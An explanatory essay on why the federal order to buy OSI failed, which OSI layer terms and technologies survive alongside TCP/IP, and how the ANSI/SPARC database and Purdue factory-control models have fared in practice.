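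By then the sites had plenty of software to choose from. The first experimental versions of TCP date from 1974, according to the National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985), and programmers had written many others by 1982. The department paid contractors for this work, including MIT, Berkeley and the engineering company BBN, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*.

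The National Science Foundation began funding regional networks in 1985 and a national backbone to link them in 1987, all using TCP/IP. To join, a university had to use TCP/IP for the data it exchanged over the foundation's network, but it could keep other protocols for its own machines.

The Defense Department also allowed waivers from its TCP requirement on the Defense Data Network, its main operational network, so the existence of waivers alone cannot explain why the later order to buy OSI failed.

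### The advice of 1985

While the Defense Department required TCP/IP, the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) was working to make OSI protocols the standard for all federal agencies. In May 1983 the two bodies jointly asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, for a recommendation. The council's committee included engineers from IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell, all of which invested in OSI. It also included Lawrence Landweber, who helped build one of the American networks. The Internet's engineers reissued the committee's February 1985 report as RFC 942, part of the numbered series that also contains their standards.

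The committee compared TCP with TP-4, the class of OSI transport protocol that most resembled it. It found the two "functionally equivalent", with no significant difference in security, and thought new applications would take similar effort to write for either. It argued for TP-4 because the rest of the world was adopting it, so the department could buy ordinary commercial products whose makers spread their costs over many customers. The committee expected savings of 30 to 80 per cent, depending on the case.

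The committee also worried about delay, because it expected the department's investment in TCP networks to grow by 50 to 100 per cent in the next eighteen months. If the department waited several years, nearly all its networks would use TCP and a hasty conversion would be very expensive. The committee set out three options.

| Option | What the department would do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
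|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt TP-4 alongside TCP at once and prefer it for new networks | Fewer systems to convert later | Commitment before a full demonstration |
| 2 | Announce the intention, then decide after a demonstration of up to 18 months | Less risk | More systems to convert, and a longer period with both protocols |
| 3 | Keep TCP and defer any decision | No cost of transition | Dearer products and poor connections to outsiders |

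A majority recommended Option 1 and a minority Option 2. Both groups wanted the department to move eventually to TP-4 alone, even though no large operational network used it yet. Their estimate of the savings therefore depended on a forecast of what other customers would buy. Two years later Barton Burstein, a marketing manager at the networking company Ungermann-Bass, still saw "no product" for OSI and estimated that TCP/IP was five to six times ahead in customers and vendors.

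Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications, agreed with the committee's goal but not with the majority's timetable. In April 1985 he wrote that TP-4 was not yet available as a proven commercial product, and told the Defense Communications Agency to plan for Option 2. In a July 1987 memorandum, reproduced in *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (Latham, 1988), he adopted OSI's mail and file transfer protocols as experimental alternatives to the department's own. They would become full standards once the government formally approved its OSI purchasing rules, and the only mandatory ones two years after that.

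Official support for OSI also prompted its rivals to act. According to the History of Computer Communications chapter, leaders of the TCP/IP community saw that they had to promote their protocols more aggressively to survive. In August 1986 the consultant Dan Lynch brought them together with representatives of 65 vendors to explain how to build TCP/IP products properly. The first issue of his newsletter, in 1987, listed more than 140 vendors selling or developing such products.

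### What the purchasing rule required

The purchasing rules took the form of the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a selection from the many options in the OSI standards. According to Cerf and Mills in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (1990), NIST had held workshops four times a year since 1983 at which manufacturers and users agreed on which options to build.

The first version of GOSIP, published in August 1988, covered electronic mail and file transfer and became binding on federal purchases on 15 August 1990. The second added remote use of a computer from a terminal, which agencies had to specify from October 1992. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the text of the second version, lists "to stimulate the development of commercial products" among its objectives, so the order to buy OSI was partly meant to increase the supply of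 OSI products.

The order to buy OSI was much milder than an industry report of the time, *GOSIP*, suggested when it described the rule as forcing TCP/IP into retirement. The order applied to new networks and major upgrades, so agencies could keep their existing equipment and add a few compatible machines. They could also buy other protocols for the same network "for the indefinite future". An agency could therefore comply by buying an OSI product and continue to run TCP/IP.

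An agency's head could waive the rule if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in the government did not offset. The agency had to notify two congressional committees of each waiver and publish a notice in the Federal Register. But NIST had no power to enforce GOSIP. Boland (1991), in *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile Users' Guide, Version 2*, told agencies they would have to "police" their own actions, but warned that a bidder might protest if a request for bids left out GOSIP.

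A count of waivers would understate how many agencies avoided OSI. An agency needed no waiver if it decided that GOSIP did not apply to a purchase. An agency that bought OSI products and never used them had still complied, because the rule governed only what agencies acquired. NIST extended the standard to cover use only when it proposed to make GOSIP voluntary.

Cerf and Mills published their explanation, RFC 1169, in the month the rule took effect. Mills worked at NIST, and the memo gave the official view of the Internet's governing board. They wrote that many people wrongly believed the government had ordered an immediate and total move to OSI. They considered such a move unrealistic because TCP/IP had a large installed base and few organisations had deployed commercial OSI products. ISO had also not finished its standards for routing, network management and directories. Without standard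 routing protocols, machines from different makers have no common way to exchange information about which networks they can reach, so agencies could not simply build a large OSI network from the parts GOSIP specified.

The installed base was the obstacle the National Research Council had predicted in 1985. Cerf and Mills still expected GOSIP to become more important as more products appeared, and they committed the Internet's engineers to accommodating OSI alongside TCP/IP.

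### The missing products

In an October 1991 guide for federal buyers, Boland wrote that almost every major American computer company had announced some GOSIP-compliant products, and that complete mail and file transfer products were "widely available". Laxen's 1993 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) Transition Strategy*, gives a much bleaker picture. The number of GOSIP products that had passed one industry consortium's tests had quadrupled in a year but was still below twenty. A separate register listed 62 products, from seventeen companies, that had worked with other makers' products. In 1992 only one mail product had the government's certificate of conformance, and it followed the 1984 version of the mail standard, not the 1988 version.

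Laxen took most of these figures from the trade press, but they need not contradict Boland. Many manufacturers declared that their products complied with GOSIP, and Laxen reports that about half of them failed the tests. Buyers would have seen plenty of OSI products advertised but found almost none with a certificate. Boland advised agencies not to hesitate over products for which no official tests yet existed. In September 1993, almost a year after the rule for remote terminals took effect, the government still offered no certification for that part of OSI.

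Laxen also describes a vicious circle that the rule was supposed to break. Agencies bought few OSI products because few were available and many were expensive, so manufacturers saw little reason to develop more. By his figures, 85 per cent of installed network architectures were designed by single manufacturers, such as IBM, which did not want to compete with their own products.

Agencies may never have used some of the OSI technology they bought. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, cited unnamed observers and gave no figures when it reported that most of the OSI technology bought under the government's rules "was simply left in its wrapping". The report is believable because an agency met its obligation under the rule when it made the purchase.

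OSI's file transfer standard let a user read or change a single record inside a large file on another computer, which TCP/IP's equivalent could not do. In 1991 Boland presented such extra functions as one of the main benefits of GOSIP. In 1996 he and Mulvenna, who had been NIST's contact for the rule, reported that most OSI products still transferred only whole files because customers had not asked for anything else. They also described few file transfer products and little use of remote terminals.

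### The end of the requirement

In October 1993 NIST appointed nine federal officials to reconsider the policy. Its announcement, *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility*, noted that fewer commercial products existed for OSI than for the Internet protocols, in which many agencies had already invested heavily. According to NIST's *Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, the panel's remit covered both protocol families and, where appropriate, manufacturers' own protocols.

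The panel released a draft in January 1994 and received 81 comments. Milo Medin, a panel member from NASA, reported the totals to the Internet's engineers that March. American organisations favoured the draft by two to one, while those abroad opposed it by three to one. Only a few federal agencies replied. Medin said that "real users and real vendors" liked the proposals and special interests did not, but he was hardly neutral, since he managed part of NASA's Internet project. He ended his slides by saying that reason had more or less prevailed.

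The final report came out in May. NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994) summarises its main finding, that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs. The panel advised agencies to choose standards based on cost, existing equipment, available products and the other systems they had to work with. It also recommended treating the IETF's standards as equal to those of ISO. In *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, Bradner (1994) found this recommendation especially satisfying. Bradner, who helped to manage the IETF's work, had complained the previous year that senior managers gave its standards little respect.

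In September NIST proposed making GOSIP voluntary. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, urged fellow engineers to write in support, warning that opponents would certainly write too. The Commerce Department approved the change in May 1995. The revised standard, described in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), no longer required agencies to specify OSI. It let them use any suitable open standards, including the IETF's, but did not order them to buy TCP/IP.

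### Why the orders had different results

| Order | Working software | Who ran the network | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1983: use TCP/IP | Many versions, some paid for by the Defense Department | The Defense Department | Loss of the network |
| National Science Foundation, from 1985: use TCP/IP | Much the same software, by then common in Unix | The foundation and the regional networks it funded | No connection |
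| GOSIP, 1990: buy OSI | Few certified products | Each agency ran its own | Some paperwork, or a bidder's protest |

The three conditions changed together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. The Defense Department offers a partial test, because it ran its own networks, planned to make OSI compulsory, and had the authority to set a date for it, as DARPA had done for TCP/IP. Yet in 1993 Laxen found that manufacturers' own systems still dominated the department's networks, and he recommended a long period of running old and new protocols side by side. Controlling a network was evidently not enough without products to run on it.

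Working software was also enough to spread TCP/IP where nobody ordered it. The commercial customers Crocker remembered wanted to leave OSI, though no federal mandate applied to them. The research agencies' orders probably determined when their own users switched and gave TCP/IP early users, but its later growth did not depend on such orders.

An order can succeed even if it comes before the product is ready. The Defense Department first required TCP/IP in 1978, while engineers were still revising the protocols. It then paid for software while repeating the order, and set the cutover for its research network only after that software existed. With GOSIP, NIST organised workshops and tests but left manufacturers to pay for developing the products, hoping that federal purchases would reward them. Agencies could delay those purchases, so the reward was uncertain.

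Stricter enforcement would probably not have saved GOSIP. Agencies that bought only OSI would have lost easy contact with everyone who used TCP/IP, and would still have had to find products that passed the tests. Boland lists Britain, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden among the countries that had written or were writing their own OSI profiles, and Maathuis and Smit date the end of European governments' OSI-only policy to 1994, the year the American panel reported. A peculiarity of American purchasing law is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of GOSIP's failure.

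## Which parts of OSI are still in use?

Engineers still use four of OSI's layer numbers (2, 3, 4 and 7) every day because they are handy for describing networks that run on TCP/IP. A few OSI technologies also remain in service, including a routing protocol and the certificates that identify secure websites. These lasted because they worked without the rest of the OSI protocols.

### Layer numbers in product documents

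Companies still use OSI's layer numbers to describe load balancers, which share incoming traffic among several servers. In the user guide *What is a Network Load Balancer?*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, places the product at the fourth layer of the OSI model. F5, which sells competing software, explains to its customers that a layer 4 load balancer uses the addresses and port numbers in the first few packets to choose a server and doesn't look at the content. A layer 7 load balancer reads the web request itself, so it can send requests for video to one group of servers and requests for text to another.

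F5 admits that the terms "layer 4" and "layer 7" are "not strictly accurate" for load balancers. A layer 4 balancer also uses IP addresses, which belong to layer 3, and HTTP, the web's protocol, combines the functions of layers 5, 6 and 7. But F5 still uses the term "layer 7", and buyers who read it know that the product can sort traffic by web address.

People use the lower layer numbers in the same way. A layer 2 switch forwards Ethernet frames within a local network, and a layer 3 switch can also route IP packets between networks. The equipment maker Cisco expects candidates for its entry-level certificate to explain both (*CCNA Exam v1.0 (200-301)*). In *OSI Deprogrammer*, a book-length attack on the model, Graham (2023), who programs network software, observes that people who use these numbers mean Ethernet, IP, and TCP or UDP, and that many pay no attention to where the numbers came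 from.

### How exams keep the terms alive

The first objective of CompTIA's (2023) Network+ exam, a common first certificate for network technicians, is to explain the OSI model, with all seven layers listed. Candidates also learn to look for faults by working up or down the model. If a web page won't load, a technician working upwards checks the cable (layer 1), the switch port (2), the IP address and route (3), whether a firewall blocks the TCP port (4), and finally the web server (7). CompTIA does not mention layers 5 and 6 again in the objectives.

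Network+ preparation books follow the exam's content. The opening chapter of one, O'Reilly's *Networking Models, Ports, Protocols, and Services*, introduces OSI as one of the most important concepts in networking. Practical Networking's *the truth about the osi model*, written by a trainer, recommends a five-layer model instead but concedes that much teaching and certification material still uses OSI. CompTIA bases its exams on expert workshops and industry surveys, so terms that engineers already use get into the exam, and newcomers then learn them by studying for it.

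The cycle began earlier in university teaching. Graham traces it to Andrew Tanenbaum's 1981 textbook *Computer Networks*, which had the OSI diagram on its cover. Research papers of the time referred to the model because researchers expected real networks to be built on it, so students had to know the model to understand the papers. Some of those students became professors and wrote their own textbooks.

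*The OSI Deprogrammer* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for Internet addresses, names Cisco's certifications as the main reason that OSI remains relevant. That was already out of date for Cisco's entry-level exam, the CCNA. "Compare and contrast OSI and TCP/IP models" was the first item on an earlier list of exam topics (Cisco, 2016). In *Cisco CCNA Updates*, Bogart (2019) compared that list with the one for the February 2020 exam, which has no equivalent item.

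Cisco's (2026) topic list for the next version of the CCNA exam does not name OSI, but six items contain "Layer 2", and three of those also contain "Layer 3". *CCNA v1.1 vs CCNA v2.0* (Browning, 2026) says candidates can take the new version from 3 February 2027. Cisco warns that related topics may come up in any exam, so a question on the model is still possible. Even so, use of the layer numbers evidently no longer depends on Cisco requiring anyone to study the model.

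### The OSI technology that survived

IS-IS (Intermediate System to Intermediate System) is a protocol that routers inside one organisation's network use to tell each other which links are working, so that each can calculate the best paths. ISO standardised it for CLNP, the OSI counterpart of IP, and in 1990 the Internet's engineers published a way for it to carry IP routes as well. Routers send IS-IS messages directly in link-layer frames, so the protocol depends on neither CLNP nor IP, and engineers could later extend it to IPv6 by defining new fields. That independence probably explains much of why it is still in use. Large Internet providers still run it, but beginners seldom encounter it. CompTIA lists IS-IS among its acronyms but not among the routing protocols that candidates must describe.

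X.509 is the format of the certificates that browsers check when they open a secure connection. A certificate ties a name, such as a website's, to a cryptographic key, and carries the signature of an authority that vouches for the link. X.509 began as the security part of X.500, OSI's standard for a directory of people and organisations. The designers of SSL, the 1990s protocol that became Transport Layer Security (TLS), adopted it for their certificates. Because a certificate is a piece of data, a browser can check it whichever network delivered it. Crawford (2021), in *the actual osi model*, a newsletter essay on the OSI protocols, considers X.509 nearly intact, while Graham thinks its maintainers have changed it mainly to suit SSL. Both can be right, since the basic format has stayed the same while its users have added to what a certificate can hold.

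ASN.1 (Abstract Syntax Notation One) is a way to describe the structure of messages, with rules for encoding those messages as bytes. It survives largely as part of other standards, such as X.509 certificates and LDAP, so replacing it would also mean replacing a great deal of working software.

The Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP) is a simplified way to query an X.500-style directory over TCP/IP. Crawford describes X.500 as "too complex to live, but too important to die". LDAP's designers kept the directory but dropped most of what clients had to implement to reach it. Companies use LDAP to look up staff accounts and permissions, particularly with Microsoft's software.

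Complete OSI stacks also remain in a few regulated industries. A reader commenting on *Response* noted that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange text messages over a seven-layer OSI network, and expected this to continue for at least ten years. Graham found OSI protocols in the electricity industry, where regulators had required them, though TCP/IP often replaced the lower layers.

### Why layers 5 and 6 are hardly used

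The session and presentation layers solved problems that were shrinking while ISO's committees were still writing the standards. According to Graham, the session layer's main job was to manage links on which only one side could send at a time, as with many 1970s terminals. Soon most links carried traffic in both directions at once.

The presentation layer was meant to handle differences such as the one between EBCDIC, the character code of IBM's mainframes, and ASCII, which most other machines used. The 2024 post on the APNIC Blog explains that the Internet's engineers avoided much of the problem by defining one imaginary ASCII terminal that every machine had to imitate. Graham adds that the format is now part of the data. A PDF file has the same bytes on a phone as on a mainframe, so the network has nothing to translate.

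Even networks that ran OSI made little use of its session and presentation layers. Graham examined traffic in industries that had to use OSI, including the power grid. He found that the session layer did nothing after negotiating at the start of each connection, and that the presentation layer negotiated either something both sides already knew, such as ASN.1, or nothing in particular.

*Response* objects that the functions of OSI's upper layers still exist. XML and JSON are standard ways to encode data, and HTTP does some of what OSI's designers wanted from the session layer. This is true, but each application now brings its own version of these functions, so engineers have no separate layer to buy, replace or discuss. A Honeywell veteran who assigned students the IEEE Spectrum article on OSI's failure wrote that, even after studying the model in the 1980s, he had never understood why layers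 5, 6 and 7 needed to be separate.

Because nothing occupies these layers, people assign protocols to them by matching names. Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and IBM have all placed NetBIOS, an old protocol for office networks, in the session layer because it offers "sessions". Graham points out that a NetBIOS session is a connection, which belongs to layer 4.

### Two hard cases, TLS and QUIC

TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, normally runs between TCP and HTTP. The latest version of HTTP instead uses QUIC, a newer protocol that runs on top of UDP, does the work of TCP and has TLS built in.

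A protocol can be placed in a layer by what it runs on or by what it provides. The two methods give the same layer for IP and TCP but different layers for TLS and QUIC.

| Question | TLS | QUIC |
|---|---|---|
| What does it provide to the program above? | A reliable, encrypted stream of data (layer 4) | Several reliable, encrypted streams (layer 4) |
| What does it run on? | TCP, so layer 5 or higher | UDP, so layer 5 or higher |
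| What else does it do? | Lets two machines resume an earlier session (5) | Keeps a connection going when an address changes (5) |

Teaching charts often put TLS in layer 6 because they treat encryption as a way of presenting data. The *Response* blogger calls people who do this "dead wrong" and points to the word "transport" in TLS's name. One of his readers made a better argument. The same charts usually put web cookies, which identify a returning visitor, in layer 5. A server that followed the model would receive an encrypted cookie at layer 5, where it couldn't read it, pass it up to layer 6 for decryption, and then send it back down to layer 5. So at least one of the placements must be wrong. OSI's own security standard, X.800, doesn't settle the matter, because according to Graham it allows encryption at any layer.

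People also disagree about which OSI layer QUIC belongs to. Graham uses it as evidence that transport functions keep moving upwards, in this case to layer 7. George Michaelson, who worked on early OSI software, replies to Graham in APNIC Blog's *That OSI model refuses to die* (2023). He describes QUIC as a session layer because it keeps track of the state of a conversation while the network underneath changes. A TCP connection is tied to the addresses at both ends, so it breaks when a phone moves from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. QUIC gives the connection its own identifier, which stays the same when the addresses change.

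AWS's layer 4 load balancer picks a server for TCP traffic using a calculation on the addresses, the port numbers and the TCP sequence number. If it did the same for every QUIC packet, a phone that changed networks during a download could be sent to a different server. So once a QUIC connection has begun, the load balancer reads a server number inside the connection identifier. AWS still describes the product as working at the fourth layer of the OSI model.

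If an exam requires a single layer number, layer 4 is the best answer for both protocols, because the program above uses either one in place of plain TCP. However, each of them runs on top of another layer 4 protocol.

### The argument for dropping the model

Graham wants OSI removed from teaching, certification and most of Wikipedia, except as "a historic footnote about 1970s mainframes". He argues that textbook writers have redefined the lower four layers to match Ethernet and TCP/IP without saying so, and that everyone invents their own meaning for the upper layers, so a student who reads the actual standard will do worse in the exam.

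Graham's most useful point is that Ethernet and the Internet are separate networks, though textbooks present layers 2 and 3 as two functions of one network. Both networks do much the same thing, forwarding packets towards an address, and one happens to carry the other. He cites a text in which a router "changes" the Ethernet addresses on a packet, when it really builds a new frame.

Graham is less reliable on history. He writes that people who didn't understand networking created OSI, but Zimmermann, for one, had already worked on Cyclades. Graham also calls the model useless from the day it was written. He dismisses as nonsense a wall chart of 1980s protocols, arranged by OSI layer, from Network General, where he later worked. But a commenter on *Response* who used to repair networks for many customers remembers a similar chart as one of his most useful diagrams for years, because it showed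 how rival systems corresponded.

An older objection concerns the cost of layers themselves. Bush (2002), in *Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy*, also known as RFC 3439, includes a section headed "Layering Considered Harmful". Two layers may both correct the same errors, and one layer may hide information that another needs, such as the size of its packets. Bush's main example is IP carried over ATM, a technology that cuts all traffic into cells of 53 bytes, of which 48 hold data. A TCP acknowledgement is 40 bytes long. Extra headers bring it to 56 bytes, which is too much for one cell, so it takes two:

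40 + 8 + 8 = 56 bytes, sent as 2 × 53 = 106 bytes

The original packet makes up less than 40 per cent of what the line carries. For typical traffic on a 44.7-megabit line, Bush puts the total overhead at about 31 per cent. He proposed removing layers of equipment, and describes network operators first dropping ATM and then running IP directly over optical fibre.

Bush's figures are strong evidence against stacking too many protocols, but little evidence against using the names of OSI's seven layers. He blames TCP/IP's layering as well as OSI's, and engineers can refer to a "layer 2 problem" without adding bytes to a packet.

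### The replies, and what harm the vocabulary does

Michaelson agrees with part of Graham's criticism but defends the lower layers because engineers' understanding of networks is closely tied to them. He calls a model "a basis for mutual understanding and further discussion". He admits he is biased after years of working on OSI. In a comment below his post, though, he says one of his projects turned all seven layers into strict boundaries between pieces of software, "with all the costs that implies". He prefers to use the model for discussion.

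The 2024 reply on the APNIC Blog mostly sides with Graham. It takes up Crawford's proposal to treat the seven layers as a model of OSI in particular and teach them alongside models of networks that people actually use. Crawford compares the usual practice to teaching small-engine repair from a diagram of the Wankel engine, which works on a different principle. The reply also criticizes the need for engineers to invent "Layer 2.5" for protocols that carry one network inside another, and prefers naming the protocol, such as Ethernet or MPLS.

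Even Graham sees no real reason to get rid of the terms "layer 2", "layer 3" and "layer 4", since words mean what people use them to mean. Two engineers who say "layer 3" both mean IP, and it makes no practical difference that ISO's committee first had a different kind of network in mind.

The harm is easier to find where people treat the model as a rule. Graham recalls that some engineers in the 1990s opposed SSL because it did not fit the layers, although the Internet badly needed encryption. Designers still accuse each other of "layer violations". In *Layer violations considered harmful?*, an IETF mailing-list discussion, the editor of the Internet's 1996 statement of architectural principles says he looked for a source that justified a rule against them and found none, even in Zimmermann's paper on the model. The closest source is probably Zimmermann's tenth principle, which gave each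 layer interfaces only with its neighbours, but that was advice to a committee deciding where to divide the layers.

OSI also causes smaller problems for students. Evans (2021), in *The OSI model doesn't map well to TCP/IP*, recalls finding explanations based on OSI really confusing as a beginner, and now leaves it out when she explains networking. Graham has met many professionals with muddled ideas about layers. These are personal accounts, and none of these writers compared students who learned with and without OSI, so the size of the effect is unknown. Learning layers 5 and 6 is the clearest waste, since students memorise them for an exam and then almost never use them.

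Crawford's proposal would remove most of that waste without anyone having to change how they talk. It seems practical, because Cisco dropped the comparison of models from its CCNA topics in 2020 but still uses the terms "layer 2" and "layer 3" in them.

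## Which layered models lasted in databases, factories and distributed computing?

Of three other well-known reference models, the Purdue model of factory control has been used most in practice. Plant engineers still use its level numbers to sort equipment and decide where to put firewalls. Teachers still use the three-level database architecture of 1975, and commercial products follow it loosely. ISO's Reference Model of Open Distributed Processing, from the 1990s, has had the same formal backing as OSI, but few working designers use it.

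The database and factory models call their parts levels, but the parts are stacked layers like OSI's.

### Three levels for a database

Early database programs usually depended on how records were arranged in the files, so anyone who rearranged the files also had to rewrite the programs. In 1971 a task group of CODASYL, the industry body that had designed the programming language COBOL, proposed a partial remedy. O'Reilly's *Three-level ANSI-SPARC Data Base Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains that the group separated one description of the whole database from smaller descriptions for particular users. In 1975 a study group of the American National Standards Institute's Standards Planning and Requirements Committee (ANSI/SPARC) proposed a three-level architecture. FDT, a bulletin for database researchers, reprinted the group's interim report as an issue.

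Burns, Fong and colleagues (1985), in *Reference Model for DBMS Standardization*, the report of a later ANSI/SPARC task group, summarise the three levels:

- The external level has a separate description of the data for each kind of application.
- The conceptual level has a single description of everything the organisation keeps data about, including the rules the data must obey.
- The internal level describes how the database stores the data, such as the layout of files and the routes for finding a record.

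The database software translates requests from one level to the next. Programs refer only to the external level, so in principle an administrator can change the storage, or add new kinds of data, without affecting the programs. Database specialists call this data independence.

Suppose a firm keeps records on 10,000 employees, with a number, name, department, birth date and salary for each. That list of fields belongs to the conceptual level. The telephone switchboard's external view contains only names and departments. The database stores the records in order of employee number in 100 blocks of 100, and the disk reads one block at a time. When an operator asks for the 50 people in Sales, the database reads all 100 blocks, because those people could be anywhere in the file.

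The administrator then re-sorts the file by department and adds a one-block index showing where each department begins. The 50 Sales records are now together in one or two blocks, and the same request takes at most three reads. This changes the internal level and its mapping to the conceptual level, but not the switchboard's view or the operator's request. *Data independence*, a teaching page from Edinburgh Napier University, also gives the opposite case, in which a department wants to see the same data in a new form and the conceptual level does not change.

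The architecture also divided the work among three roles. An enterprise administrator would decide what information the organisation needed and write the conceptual description. Application administrators would write the external descriptions, and a database administrator, the only one of these titles to become common, would design the storage.

### Do database products follow the three levels?

Textbook writers disagree about whether database products follow the three-level architecture. Elmasri and Navathe (2016) state in their textbook slides that commercial products do not explicitly use the architecture, although it helps to explain them. C. J. Date, cited in University of Scranton course notes, considered it an ideal that few products, if any, fully achieve. But O'Reilly's *Architecture of a Relational Database Management System (RDBMS)*, from another textbook, describes relational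 databases as supporting all three levels.

Both sides are partly right. Relational databases, which keep their data in tables, have separate commands for creating a view (external), a table (conceptual) and an index (internal), so the switchboard example would work in any of the main products. But the products don't enforce the separation. A program can usually skip the external level and query the tables directly. Many products also don't allow some updates through a view that combines several tables, so splitting a table in two may still require rewriting a program.

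Even the partial match is weak evidence that the architecture influenced products. CODASYL had already separated users' descriptions of a database from the main one, and the IBM researcher Ted Codd made data independence an explicit aim when he proposed relational databases in 1970. At the University of Wisconsin, *A Project for Evaluating ANSI/SPARC Architecture* aimed to test whether the three levels were feasible by building them, while the ANSI group was still studying the idea.

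The architecture had less success in the study group's main purpose, which was to identify interfaces that committees could standardise. Its diagram numbered the interfaces up to at least 38, and Burns and colleagues list the excess of interfaces among its drawbacks. They also found that the boundaries between a database and the software around it were "rarely explicit" in existing products. Some makers had built operating system functions into the database to make it faster. The task group therefore proposed standardising only two interfaces, one between the database and the tools that use it, and one between the database and the operating system.

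The vocabulary did reach some product documents. Teradata's *SPARC Three Schema Architecture* (2021), part of the manual for a commercial database, uses the three levels to introduce the product. But Teradata places the database software and the file system at the conceptual level, where ANSI/SPARC put a description of the organisation's data. Readers can still follow the explanation, just as engineers can follow OSI's layer numbers.

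### The Purdue model of a factory

Theodore Williams of Purdue University edited the factory model for a committee of an international workshop on industrial computing. According to *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM?*, a page on a website about the Purdue work, his text dates from May 1988 and the Instrument Society of America (ISA) published it as a book in October 1989. Engineers often call the model PERA, but PERA, the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture, is a broader method, begun in 1989, that reused the model's levels.

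The Computer-Integrated Manufacturing (CIM) Reference Model Committee wanted factories to connect their computers. *Why a CIM Reference Model?*, the opening chapter of the committee's book, describes a fast plant-wide network that would give production data to any employee who needed it. The committee hoped to lower costs or raise output, and wanted its model to be "descriptive rather than prescriptive". *What is the Purdue Reference Model for CIM?* explains that the book covers only work that computers could foreseeably do. The book leaves out marketing and finance, but defines how the plant exchanges information with them.

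The table compares the tasks that the Purdue engineers assigned to each level with the equipment that network engineers now place there.

| Level | Task in the Purdue model | Typical contents now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Schedule production for the whole plant and keep overall records | Business systems, such as billing; some diagrams add a level 5 |
| 3.5 | None | Buffer zone between office and plant |
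| 3 | Plan and report on the work of one area | Scheduling and performance monitoring |
| 2 | Supervise and optimise a group of machines | Operators' control screens |
| 1 | Control machines directly | Programmable controllers |
| 0 | Carry out the physical work | Motors, valves, sensors |

*PERA Appendices (2001)* applies the levels to steel, paper, petrochemical and pharmaceutical plants. In the steel plant, the level 4 system fits a customer's order into the overall schedule, and a level 3 system plans the hot-rolling area's part of the work. Level 2 computers set targets for the rolling machines, and level 1 controllers keep adjusting each machine to meet them. Information about output and materials travels back up the levels.

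This hierarchy sorts tasks by who directs whom and over what period. It doesn't specify how to connect systems or show which tasks exchange data. The Purdue engineers drew a separate diagram for the data exchanges.

### How the levels entered standards

ISA-95, the ISA's standard for linking business software to factory control, adopted the Purdue levels. A late draft, ISA's *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (1999), limits its scope to the interface between levels 3 and 4, where an office system sends a production order to the plant and receives the results. The committee hoped to reduce the risk, cost and errors of building that link, and left users free to keep their existing methods. Its members included Williams and people from equipment makers such as Honeywell and Rockwell Automation, the business software company SAP, and customers including DuPont and Eli Lilly. The draft reprints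 more than fifty pages from the Purdue model.

Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022) dates the finished ISA-95 standard to 2000 and its current international edition, IEC 62264-1, to 2013. ISA-95 also reached product interfaces through the OPC Foundation, an industry group whose standards let machines and software from different makers exchange data. The group has built a specification on ISA-95, and the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* explains the levels to programmers who use that specification.

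### From a list of tasks to a network plan

Carhart (2026), who responds to cyberattacks on industrial sites, describes in *Let's Talk About Why all this OT Stuff is Connected* how factories came to need a network plan. Each manufacturer once designed its own devices and protocols, and many plants had no outside connection. Manufacturers then switched to Windows computers and Ethernet, which were cheaper to buy and easier to find technicians for. Some plants plugged their machines into the office network. The industry came to prefer a buffer zone at "level 3.5", between the office network above and the plant below.

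The Purdue engineers' original model had no level 3.5. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, describe it as a later addition that became common in practice. It typically consists of two firewalls with a few shared machines between them. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems (2025)* lists a production records server as one of these machines. The plant sends a copy of its records there, and office staff can read it without a direct connection to a controller. An attacker who breaks into the office network therefore still has to get past level 3.5 to reach the controllers.

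A second ISA committee, ISA-99, wrote the security standards that became IEC 62443. Under these standards, an operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls each connection between zones, called a conduit. The Purdue levels provided ready-made zones. Cisco's *Converged Plantwide Ethernet (CPwE) Design and Implementation Guide* calls the Purdue model "common and well-understood" in manufacturing and uses the ISA-99 committee's version of it. Cisco wrote the guide with Rockwell Automation, a maker of factory controls, which announced version 2.0 in April 2010 (Rockwell Automation, 2010). In *Reference Architectures for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, the two companies, which sell the equipment for their design, report that numerous customers have adopted it but don't say how many.

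Better evidence of the Purdue model's use comes from people with less to sell. Carhart says most industrial manufacturers now install very similar systems across the Purdue levels, so network maps and addresses look alike in different industries and countries. This saves money, but it also lets an attacker reuse the same method at many sites. The factory test bed in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0 (2026)* has separate zones for the office, the buffer, the shop floor and old equipment, following IEC 62443 and the Purdue model. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks (2025)*, a study of industrial equipment exposed to the Internet, uses the levels to explain how such equipment fits together. The model is still far from universal, and Carhart often finds manufacturers with thin profit margins running offices and machines on one undivided network.

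### Has the cloud made the Purdue model obsolete?

A sensor that sends its readings straight to a cloud service bypasses every level between the machine and the office. In 2022, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, therefore called the six-level Purdue model obsolete for plants that manage equipment through the cloud. *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, published by the security training company SANS Institute, describes an earlier debate, held at a 2019 conference and titled "Is the Purdue Model Dead". Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of office and factory networks had killed it. His opponent, Joel Langill, conceded that it was "probably dead" as a network architecture but defended it as a way to classify equipment.

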